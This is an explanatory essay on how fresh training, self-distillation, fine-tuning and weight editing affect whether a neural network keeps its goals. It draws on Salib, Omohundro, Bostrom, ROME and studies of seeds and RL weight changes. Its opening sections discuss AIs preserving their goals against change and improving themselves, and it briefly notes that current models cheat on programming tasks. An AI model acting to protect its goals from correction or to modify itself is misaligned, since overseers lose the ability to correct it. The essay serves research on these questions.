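# Fresh training, self-distillation, fine-tuning and weight editing: how well each preserves a neural network's goals

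## Why it might matter how an AI changes itself

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, called its weights. Large language models and most other leading AI systems are neural networks. To improve one, engineers either change its weights or make another network to replace it, and an AI able to do this work could apply the same methods to itself. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether the choice of method matters for the AI's goals. Some think building a successor is riskier for an AI than altering itself. Others think the AI faces the same problem either way, because the resulting system may no longer pursue the AI's original goals.

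### Four procedures

A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a table of sensor readings, into an output by multiplying and adding numbers through many layers. The multipliers are the network's weights. A program sets them automatically during training. It feeds the network examples, scores the outputs with a formula called the objective function, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this a very large number of times. When the score depends on the results of the network's actions, engineers call it a reward.

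Suppose a water company uses an AI to decide which pipes its crews should repair. Its trainers rewarded it for reducing the water lost to leaks, and it does the job well. The company now lets it improve itself.

The AI could use fresh training, which means filling a new network with random weights and training it on the company's repair records. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so a different seed gives a different starting point. The AI could instead use distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The AI would be the teacher, and the student would be scored on how closely its ranking of the pipes matches the AI's. If the student has the AI's architecture (its arrangement of layers) but starts from different weights, this is called self-distillation into a new network.

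The AI could also fine-tune itself by keeping its present weights and training them further, perhaps on records from a district the company has just taken over. Or it could make a weight edit by calculating a change to a few chosen weights and applying it without an ordinary training run, for instance to correct what the network has stored about the mains in one street.

Fresh training and distillation create a second network alongside the original, while fine-tuning and weight editing change the weights of the original network. This distinction is only rough, because an AI that saves its weights before fine-tuning also ends up with two networks. Also, a training step and a direct edit both add something to the same weights.

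### What counts as a goal

A goal here means a stable pattern in what a network chooses, including in situations its training did not cover. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose argument appears below, similarly says that readers may treat all talk of an AI's reasons and fears as metaphor, as long as the AI acts as if it had them.

Unfamiliar situations matter because several different goals can produce the same behavior in training. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest took one key, and only opened chests earned reward. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys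 were worthless. It still gathered all the keys before it opened the last chest. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a network learns to pursue something that went along with reward in training and keeps pursuing it when it no longer brings reward. The water company's AI might likewise have learned either to cut leaks or to send crews to the oldest pipes. In a district where the oldest pipes leak most, nobody could tell which of these goals it had learned.

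People also can't look up a network's goal directly. The objective function is part of the training program, and the trained network runs without it. Whatever the network learned to pursue is, in Salib's words, "spread chaotically across billions of parameters" (weights). Observers therefore have to infer a network's goals from its behavior or from measurements of its internal activity.

Asking a network how it would like to change is a poor way to find out. In the summer of 2025, someone asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it replied that it would like a better memory for context across conversations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report this exchange in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the answer little weight, because language models will also tell a user that they are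 hungry.

### Reasons to keep a goal

In an early and influential paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all capable AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes. Self-modification raises the stakes because its effects last. An AI that makes its algorithms more efficient keeps the benefit, but if the same change subtly shifts its goals, it may act badly from then on by the standard of its old goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion.

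The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term goal-content integrity for an agent's aim of preserving its final goals, which are those it pursues for themselves. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom repeated the argument in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reason is instrumental, so the agent need not value constancy for its own sake. The argument doesn't extend to subgoals, which any sensible agent revises as it learns.

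The argument assumes that an agent judges future states by its present values. Let V_t be the agent's values at time t, and s_t the state of the world at that time. An agent that chooses actions at time 0 to maximize the expected sum of V_0(s_t) has reason to protect its present values. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of V_t(s_t) judges each state by the values it will hold by then, so it does best by adopting values that are very easy to satisfy. A commenter drew this contrast in a LessWrong discussion, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes much the same distinction in a formal study, where agents resist a change of goal when they evaluate the future with their current one.

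Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or discard part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's site, suggests that a defeated military system would also accept a change that kept some of its original goals rather than be completely destroyed.

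*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025), which has been discussed on LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. The paper accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, but argues that an agent that drops a goal is not being irrational, because it no longer has the goal it would be failing to pursue. One critic responded with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that she is irrational at the moment she chooses not to press it, since she still wants a blue wall and knows that she is preventing one. Southan replied that she can foresee the failure and still consider it irrelevant, because by then the goal will not be hers.

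The dispute is about what having a goal involves, and predicting behavior may not require settling it. If a network's choices favor fewer leaks across a wide range of situations, including ones where it can change itself, it will tend to reject changes that it expects to cause leaks, whether or not rationality requires this. Southan grants that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. Decision theory also provides some support for the instrumental claim. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, found a bias toward preserving desires even in agents whose desires are selected at random.

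### Salib's argument

Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason to hold back. People usually expect the opposite, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. The paper takes the standard argument that advanced AI endangers humans and applies it to an AI considering whether to build a better one. That argument has three premises: any level of ability can go with any goal, capable agents tend to seek resources and their own survival, and it is hard to give a system the goals one intends.

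Salib's main example is an AI, AI1, whose human makers rewarded it for producing paper clips. AI1 considers creating a more capable system, AI2. If it gives AI2 a different task, such as collecting steel, the two may come into conflict over resources. So AI1 copies its own objective function into AI2. This may make the conflict worse, because if the function credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, AI2 becomes a more capable competitor.

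AI1 can close that gap by having both systems share the same running instance of one objective function, so that whatever counts as success for one counts for the other. Salib writes that AI1 could do this either by existing alongside AI2 or by retraining its own weights on new data to become AI2.

The arrangement still fails because of goal misgeneralization. AI1's training rewarded it for making paper clips, but it may have learned to pursue bending metal into the shape of a clip. AI2, training on the same objective function, may discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. AI2 would then do better on the objective function but fail at what AI1 actually pursues, because it diverts metal from bending. AI1 cannot rule this out by restricting AI2 to familiar methods, since AI2 is meant to find better ones.

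Salib expects misgeneralization to be the normal result of reward-based training. Many goals coincide with the intended one during training, and the learner is likely to find one of them before it finds the intended goal. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. Thinking about food, for example, helps a person decide what to do in the morning far more than thinking about genetic fitness does. Finally, developers tend to discard systems that openly pursue reward itself.

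Before AI1 could pass on its real goal, the bending, instead of the objective function, it would have to find that goal among its weights and understand it. Human researchers face the same problem with AI1. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as for people, and that an AI which understood the risk would put off improving itself until it had solved the problem. Salib expects AIs to recognize the danger before they can improve themselves, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk but few can advance machine learning.

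In this argument, retraining one's own weights carries the same risk as training a separate system. AI1's decision depends only on whether the resulting system will pursue AI1's goals. If it won't, AI1 has no reason to create that system or to become it. In a footnote, Salib sets aside the objection that AI1 survives retraining but not replacement, along with puzzles about identity like the ship of Theseus.

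Software agents can copy themselves and move between machines, so the survival of one particular implementation need not matter much to them. Bostrom suggests that continuity of goals may be a key part of what survival means for such agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, likewise finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals constant. An AI's identity and its goals can change independently. An exact copy of the water company's AI on another machine is a second object with the same pattern of choices. After a bad round of fine-tuning, the original may still be the same file on the same machine but have a different pattern of choices.

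Salib considers two forms of improvement that the argument seems not to cover, since neither involves new training. In one, AI1 makes millions of exact copies of itself and has them work in parallel. The copies start with identical goals, but Salib points out that large groups, such as corporations, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. The copies may also compete. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so the learned goal may well refer to the system that has it. A copy would be AI1's rival if its goal was to bend metal itself, but it would help AI1 if its goal was for AI1 in particular to bend metal.

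The other apparent exception is faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is a limited and fairly low-risk improvement, though it might require a semiconductor factory and so attract human attention. Salib still sees some danger to the AI's goals, and borrows an example from Bostrom. A software emulation of a human brain, running at very high speed, would face different opportunity costs from the person it emulated and would find the slow physical world awkward to deal with. The example shows that priorities can shift while the weights stay fixed, but it gives no reason to think the shift would be as large as one that retraining could cause.

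### Replies

Salib also posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One commenter asked why an AI would need to create another system, when it could add training data or alter its own weights in small steps, check each result, and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib replied that the altered AI might not share the original's goals, and in that case would not want to restore the backup.

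That answers the proposal if the altered AI decides whether to restore the backup. It is a weaker answer if the original keeps running, tests the altered version and controls whether that version takes over. Another reader similarly suggested experimenting on copies and releasing an improved one only when the risk of a hidden flaw is smaller than the risk of continuing without it. An AI using any of the four procedures could take the same precaution, but it would catch only the flaws that the tests can detect.

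Other critics, including Wei Dai, thought that some improvements are plainly safe. People improve themselves through practice and medication without much fear for their values. A mind running on a computer could add memory, a better processor, a calculator or a search engine without changing its core algorithms. Another commenter suggested better models of the world and narrow AIs used as tools. Salib largely conceded the point, and proposed to count as self-improvement only "improvements that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in the model's goals". This weakens the argument considerably, because an agent should almost by definition be wary of self-improvement defined this way. How far an AI could get by safer means remains an empirical question. Salib guesses that safer means are less likely to transform what a system can do, but gives no evidence for this in the reply.

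Another criticism targets the premise that AIs would find alignment about as hard as humans do. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that an AI may find another AI's mind easier to interpret than a human would, since the two might "think" in the same language. It adds that each generation would need to align only a slightly more capable successor. If similarity does help, it would presumably help most when the successor stays close to the original, as after light fine-tuning or a small edit, and least after fresh training, though this is conjecture. One commenter doubted the step-by-step scheme. Current models still cheat on short programming tasks, where a program can often catch them, and it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI has made it more trustworthy. The essay's author replied that the overseer at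 each stage would be only slightly weaker than the system it oversees, but this helps only if the first system in the chain is trustworthy.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to overcome this obstacle eventually. They write that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand the neurons in their skulls. Later ones might learn to read and edit their weights, or might design a more comprehensible kind of AI to replace the present kind. Either would weaken Salib's argument, which depends on AI1 being unable to find its own goals. But an AI that could find its goals might still not keep the ones it started with. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to correct whatever it regards as a flaw by its standards at the time, and where its drives conflict, some may not survive the correction. In their example, an AI begins with something like human curiosity and decides on reflection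 to replace it with a calculation of how much new information is worth.

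## Training steps and direct edits as changes to the same weights

An AI that learned to edit its own weights, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, would make the same kind of change that training makes. For one layer and one example, a training step and a direct edit have nearly the same formula.

### One layer and one example

Most of a layer's weights form a matrix W, a rectangular grid of numbers. The layer multiplies its input vector k (a list of numbers) by W and passes the result, Wk, to later layers. Suppose the layer receives k when the water company's AI handles a query about one street, and the AI would answer correctly if the layer's output were v. The error in the layer's output is then r = v − Wk.

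A training step scores the error as half the squared length of r and changes W in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Calculus gives the new matrix as

W + η r kᵀ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The term r kᵀ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which produces a whole grid. Mathematicians call a change of this form a rank-one update.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is a method for rewriting a single fact in a language model, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). After choosing a layer that seems to store the fact, they replace its matrix with

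W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the average of xxᵀ over typical inputs x to the layer. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. It shows how large each number in the input typically is and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. Many changes to W would make the layer output exactly v for input k. The formula gives the one that changes the outputs for typical inputs least, measured by the average squared change.

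This is also a rank-one update, and its column is the same r, so both methods push the layer's output in the same direction. They differ only in the row, which determines how strongly the change affects other inputs. If the numbers in typical inputs were uncorrelated and equally large on average, C would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the edit would be an ordinary training step with η = 1/(kᵀk).

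To see the difference, let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). The layer's output for k is (1, 0), so r = (0, 1). With η = 1, the training step adds the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0) to W. For the edit, let C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], so that the two input numbers tend to rise and fall together. Then C⁻¹k = (4/3, −2/3) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 4/3, so the edit adds the column (0, 1) times the row (1, −0.5). Both new matrices turn k into v.

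The training step and the edit change the outputs for other inputs differently. For an input (x₁, x₂), the training step adds x₁ to the second output number, while the edit adds x₁ − 0.5x₂. Over typical inputs, the square of this disturbance averages 1 for the training step and 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 for the edit.

An edit that changes a network's outputs less on average than a training step can still change them most in unusual situations, where the network's goals are hardest to check. Suppose three-quarters of typical inputs are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and the rest are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), which is consistent with this C. The training step shifts the output by 1 in every case, while the edit shifts it by 0.5 for the common inputs and 1.5 for the rarer ones.

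Ordinary training can produce nearly the same change as the edit if it also takes typical inputs into account, which is the source of the edit's advantage. Suppose the training data combine the new example with typical inputs paired with their old outputs, and the new example counts λ times as much as the typical ones. Training until the error stops falling then moves W in the same direction as the edit and covers a fraction λc/(1 + λc) of the distance, where c = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the example above, λ = 100 gives 99 percent of the distance.

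Editing also borrows gradient descent from training. ROME uses it to search for a v that makes a real network give the new answer, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also describes. The search adjusts a trial output vector, without changing the weights, until the network gives that answer. It also penalizes changes in what the network predicts about the subject more generally.

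Other methods also combine training steps with direct edits. *HiEdit* (2026) describes editors that start from an ordinary fine-tuning gradient and use small auxiliary networks to turn its column and row into a different column and row, which become the edit. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) uses plain fine-tuning, restricted to a chosen part of the network, as an editing method and reports that it outperforms specialized ones.

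Editors that change many facts at once use a version of ROME's formula with several inputs in place of k. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Moir* that for two such editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the choice of typical inputs affects the edit only through C. The text used to estimate C therefore determines which behavior the edit protects, and Wikipedia text is a poor choice for protecting mathematics and coding abilities.

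### From one step to a whole training run

A training run repeats this kind of step many times. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply a result known since the 1960s to the layers of modern networks. After plain gradient descent on T inputs, a layer's matrix is

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

W₀ is the weight matrix at the start of the run, each x is an input the layer received during training, and each e is the matching error signal multiplied by the learning rate. The layer's output for a new input is what W₀ alone would produce plus the sum of every e, each weighted by how closely its x matches the new input. If the new input is at right angles to every x, only W₀ affects the output.

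Fresh training, distillation and fine-tuning all fit this formula, with different starting matrices and error signals. A ROME edit also fits it, as a single term with an adjusted row. Each error signal in a training run depends on the weights in every layer after all the earlier steps, so in practice people have to run the training to find the sum. By contrast, someone making a ROME edit can calculate its single term from the current weights. The sum is exact only for plain gradient descent, while most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step separately.

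The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A long training run can produce a change of any rank up to the size of the matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, caps the rank at a lower value in advance. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the trainer freezes W₀ and adds a product BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows (r is now a small whole number, such as 16). B starts at zero, so the network's behavior is unchanged at first. Training adjusts only A and B.

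For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With LoRA of rank one, the total change to the matrix is a column multiplied by a row, as in a ROME edit, but training determines both the column and the row.

The weight changes made by training often have a much lower rank than the maximum allowed. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) found that LoRA updates spread their effect over far fewer directions than the limit allows. In *Behemoth* (2026), full fine-tuning to change a single fact in a small model produced a change with an effective rank under 40, out of a possible 256. So training with a narrow aim can produce something like a direct edit even without a limit on rank.

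### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a network on rewards, usually for outputs it generates itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. RL left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The changed weights were scattered through nearly every matrix, and the measured updates had about 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. If RL does leave most of a network unchanged, that would be encouraging for preserving its existing behavior.

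Later work traced much of the effect to rounding. Language models usually run on weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format so coarse that rounding can erase a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each RL step. But RL needs low learning rates to stay stable, and these make most of the resulting changes too small to survive rounding, so each step leaves about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights unchanged.

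Trainers normally keep a more precise 32-bit copy as well. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two copies in a model with 30 billion weights. From one update to the next, more than 99.4 percent of the 32-bit weights changed, but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the 16-bit weights did. Small changes build up in the 32-bit copy until some weights cross a rounding boundary. This helps explain why *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of unchanged weights falls as an RL run goes on.

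Rounding explains only part of the gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a method designed for bfloat16 and found that RL left 36 to 92 percent unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the apparent sparsity went away when they raised the learning rate. But when they compared five RL runs that started from the same model and used different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. They conclude that the structure of the starting model steers the visible changes toward particular weights.

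The count also depends on how large a difference must be to qualify as a change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sets the threshold at one percent of the standard deviation of the original weights in the same matrix. By that standard, neither of the two RL runs it examined changed any weights. The measured share of weights that RL changes can therefore range from none to nearly all, depending on the precision and the threshold.

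RL can work even when trainers let it change very few weights. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, updating only the 0.1 percent of weights to which its outputs were most sensitive. The model still improved 85 percent as much as it did with full training. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a model with about 8 billion weights to 91 percent on a test of school mathematics by training only 13 numbers. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. If training 13 numbers can improve a model's reasoning this much, a small number of changed weights is weak evidence that its goals are intact.

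### Four differences between the procedures

Fresh training, self-distillation, fine-tuning and weight editing can differ independently in four respects: the starting weights, the source of the signal, the size and shape of the change, and how well whoever makes the change can predict its effects. Although training and editing share much of their algebra, placing the four procedures on a single spectrum from fresh training to a small edit would obscure these separate differences.

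In the formula for a training run, W₀ stands for the starting weights. Fine-tuning and editing start from the network's present weights, so whatever those weights encode stays in the sum unless later terms cancel it. Fresh training starts from new weights, so the network has to learn everything again.

The shape of the difference between two networks' weights doesn't show whether they started from the same weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, examined a published fine-tuned model that turned out to be unrelated to the main published version of its supposed base model. One standard measure of how much a change is concentrated in its largest direction gave almost the same result for the difference between these two networks as for a real fine-tuning update.

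The signal determines which way the procedure moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues express several kinds of training as raising the average score of a set of responses. The methods differ in where the responses come from and what scores them. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from another source, and the network learns to make them more probable. In RL, the network generates the responses and a reward scores them. In on-policy distillation, the network also generates the responses, but a teacher network scores them.

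Where the training answers come from can matter more than how the method uses rewards. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares three methods that learn from the same fixed set of answers but treat the wrong ones differently. All three moved the weights in nearly the same direction, while an RL method that kept generating new answers moved them almost at right angles to it. In a weight edit, the editor specifies the new output that the change should produce.

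The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far each stage of training moved the weights of published models, as a fraction of the weights' overall size. Long stretches of initial training moved them by more than a third, supervised fine-tuning by about 15 percent, and RL by around a tenth of a percent. The paper also compared each change's effect on next-word predictions with that of a random change of the same size. On ordinary prose, initial training had no more effect than a random change. Supervised fine-tuning had about five times the effect, and RL had roughly 400 to 1,500 times. Because these ratios adjust for the size of the change, a supervised run that moves the weights a hundred times as far as an RL run may still change the model's behavior more in total.

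The shape of an update, meaning how its strength is spread across directions, can also mislead. Altaf found that fine-tuning updates have a few strong directions and many weak ones, so the same update can accurately be called nearly full rank or concentrated. In one test, a random change left the effective rank of the model's weights almost the same but cut its score on school mathematics from 60 percent to 5 percent. Altaf also trained a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then repeated the training with half the preferences swapped at random, so that the model could learn nothing from them. The updates from the two runs had the same shape, so measures of rank missed the difference between them, although comparing their directions revealed it.

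Whoever makes an edit can predict exactly what the edited layer will output for k and the average disturbance over the inputs that went into C. They don't know what the later layers will do with the altered output in every other situation.

Training effects are harder to calculate, but some are regular enough to forecast. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest rank-one part of an RL update, scaled it up to the strength of the whole update, and added it to the original model. The resulting model had on average 99 percent of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. They also predicted this part from early in the run, with an average error below 5 percent. Neither result held for supervised fine-tuning or distillation. A network could also reach the forecast reasoning score even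 if training had changed its preferences.

Another way to predict a training run is to rehearse it. Shiromani twice repeated a published round of preference training from its original starting point, with the data in a different order each time. In both repeats, the distance the weights moved was within one percent of the original's, and the effect per unit of distance was within four percent. This regularity would help an AI that tried changes on copies first, as one of Salib's readers suggested, but two runs that match on these measures could still produce different goals.

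The table places the procedures on all four scales. Fine-tuning has two rows because the training signal can come from outside or from the network itself.

| Procedure | Starting weights | Source of the signal | Size and shape of the change | What its maker can predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh training | Random | Data or rewards | Large, with no limit on rank | Roughly how well the network will do on familiar tasks, but not which goal it will learn |
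| Self-distillation into a new network | Different from the teacher's, usually random | The old network's outputs | Large, with no limit on rank | A close match on inputs like those in training, with less certainty elsewhere |
| Fine-tuning on outside data or rewards | The network's present weights | Example answers, preferences or rewards | From about a tenth of a percent of the weights' overall size (RL) to about 15 percent (supervised); LoRA limits the rank | Some gains from RL, using early results; side effects need testing |
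| Fine-tuning by on-policy self-distillation | The network's present weights | The same network, given extra information | Varies with the run | Better agreement with the informed version; side effects need testing |
| Weight edit | The network's present weights | A new output that the editor specifies | Confined to a few matrices; rank one for a single fact in ROME | The edited layer's output for k and the average disturbance to sampled inputs |

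Researchers call two of these procedures self-distillation. In one, the student is a new network, which would get from the water company's AI only what it learned from the AI's rankings of the pipes.

On-policy self-distillation uses the same network as teacher and student, but gives the teacher more information. For example, an AI might rank some pipes without help, then process the same cases with an engineer's report in its input. Training would adjust its weights to bring its unaided outputs closer to the ones it gives with the report. Because the student starts with all of the teacher's weights, the main risk is that training will disturb something the network already has. A test of how well a new network copies an old one therefore provides little evidence about on-policy self-distillation.

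## Starting from random weights or from the old ones

Suppose the water company's engineers replace its AI by training a new network from scratch on the same repair records and reward. They do this twice, changing only the seed. If both networks choose the same pipes, even in unfamiliar districts, the records and reward are enough to determine what a freshly trained successor will do. If the networks choose differently, part of the successor's behavior depends on chance, and the old AI can't predict it from the data alone.

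### The same training with different seeds

Most of the evidence comes from small language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes of an existing model called Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine more times each on the same collection of text. Each run used a new seed, which changed both the initial weights and how the text was divided into batches.

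Versions of the same size usually had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two networks agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa ended at about 0.5. If each network spread its answers evenly over four options, the two would agree on about 62 percent of the questions.

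Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of these seeds through training and compared the probabilities that the networks gave to every possible next word. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

The sum runs over every possible output s. For example, if one network assigns a 90 percent chance to a pipe bursting this year and another assigns 50 percent, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the networks assigned the same probabilities.

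Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases in a training run of 143,000 steps. Until about step 16, every network gives all words nearly equal probability, so their predictions are similar. By step 256 they have learned how common each word is, and their predictions are closer still. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they start to use context, each in a different way, and their predictions move sharply apart. After that the predictions slowly come together again. Larger networks reconverge faster, while the smallest hardly reconverge and finish about as far apart as they began.

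The networks' predictions of the text kept improving throughout these phases. Two networks can therefore both fit the data better while becoming less similar, so a falling training error doesn't mean that a new network is becoming more like an old one.

The networks agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words they were further apart after training than before. If choices follow the same pattern, a freshly trained successor would reproduce an AI's routine decisions but differ from it in unusual situations, where different goals lead to different choices. Larger networks agreed more, so the much larger models now in use may agree more than these did, but the largest networks tested had 410 million weights.

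Few studies have measured anything like values across seeds. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model for social stereotypes. Its two tests present pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype, and count how often the model gives that one the higher probability. The overall scores varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points. But on one test, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, compared with 3.94 points for the whole test.

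Some of that spread may be noise. Van der Wal's team also saw large differences between seeds on gender bias, and suspected that the cause was small, poorly made tests. If the differences are real, a network's average score can stay almost the same from seed to seed while particular attitudes change a lot. Yahia and colleagues found that the least biased seed on one test was not the least biased on the other, so a developer couldn't reliably reduce bias by picking a seed.

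### Repeating a training run exactly

Each of these seeds changes both the initial weights and the order of the text, so the results can't show which matters more. The PolyPythia collection includes three models, labeled "weight-seed", that seem to offer a way to find out, because they are supposed to combine the original model's data order with new initial weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that the three models meant to have different initial weights do not. The files saved at step 0 contain new random weights, but by step 1 the original model's initial weights had replaced them exactly. Anyone who used these models to isolate the effect of initial weights therefore compared networks with the same initial weights. The ordinary seed models in the studies above do not have this fault. Tang and colleagues checked three of them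 and confirmed that their initial weights differ.

The faulty models had the original's initial weights and data order, so they should have turned out almost the same as the original. But by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models that had received the text in a different order. Tang and colleagues traced the difference to the optimizer, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. For each faulty model, these averages still included one gradient calculated from the discarded weights.

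They also repeated the original run with the same initial weights, data order and version of the training software, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the processors add numbers, and therefore the rounding. They then tested how strongly a preference passed from one network to the other through unrelated data, an effect that is usually strongest between identical networks. The effect was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights but different data orders. An AI that had kept its seed, data and training code might therefore be unable to recreate itself by fresh training, whereas copying its weights would be exact and take far less computation.

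In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this sensitivity by training a network for a while, copying it, altering the copy slightly, and then training both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training led the two networks to clearly different results, but the same change made later did not.

Some training methods remove part of the starting point's influence. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the random initial weights in an image classifier. Under plain gradient descent with a low learning rate, average accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 percent for the smallest initial weights to 58.6 percent for the largest, although every version fitted more than 99.5 percent of its training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the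 gap almost unchanged. The Adam optimizer reduced it to about 4 points, and a well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate and weight decay eliminated it.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate is η and the decay strength is λ, each step multiplies what remains of the initial weights by 1 − ηλ. With both set to 0.01, less than 1 percent remains after 50,000 steps, so the W₀ term in the formula for a training run nearly vanishes. The initial weights can still affect the result through the error signals they helped determine.

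The word "forget" also overstates the finding. Das and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten seeds for each size of initial weights, so a gap of zero means only that the size no longer affects average accuracy. Two of these networks could still misclassify different images.

### Loss basins

Researchers often compare two trained networks by mixing their weights. If the networks have weights Θ₁ and Θ₂, the mixtures are (1 − α)Θ₁ + αΘ₂, with α running from 0 to 1. When every mixture performs about as well as the originals, the networks are in the same loss basin, a region of weight settings that all perform well. When performance collapses for some of the mixtures, a barrier separates the networks.

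A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they behave differently. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of its single input x with two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Swapping the two units gives a second network that computes the same function. But averaging the two networks' weights makes both incoming weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

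Barriers are more informative alongside other comparisons, such as whether two networks make the same mistakes. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of a network trained to recognize photographs on other images, including chest X-rays and clip art, and trained other networks on the same images from random weights. Two fine-tuned copies had no barrier between them and tended to make the same mistakes. Freshly trained networks had barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights, and their mistakes overlapped less.

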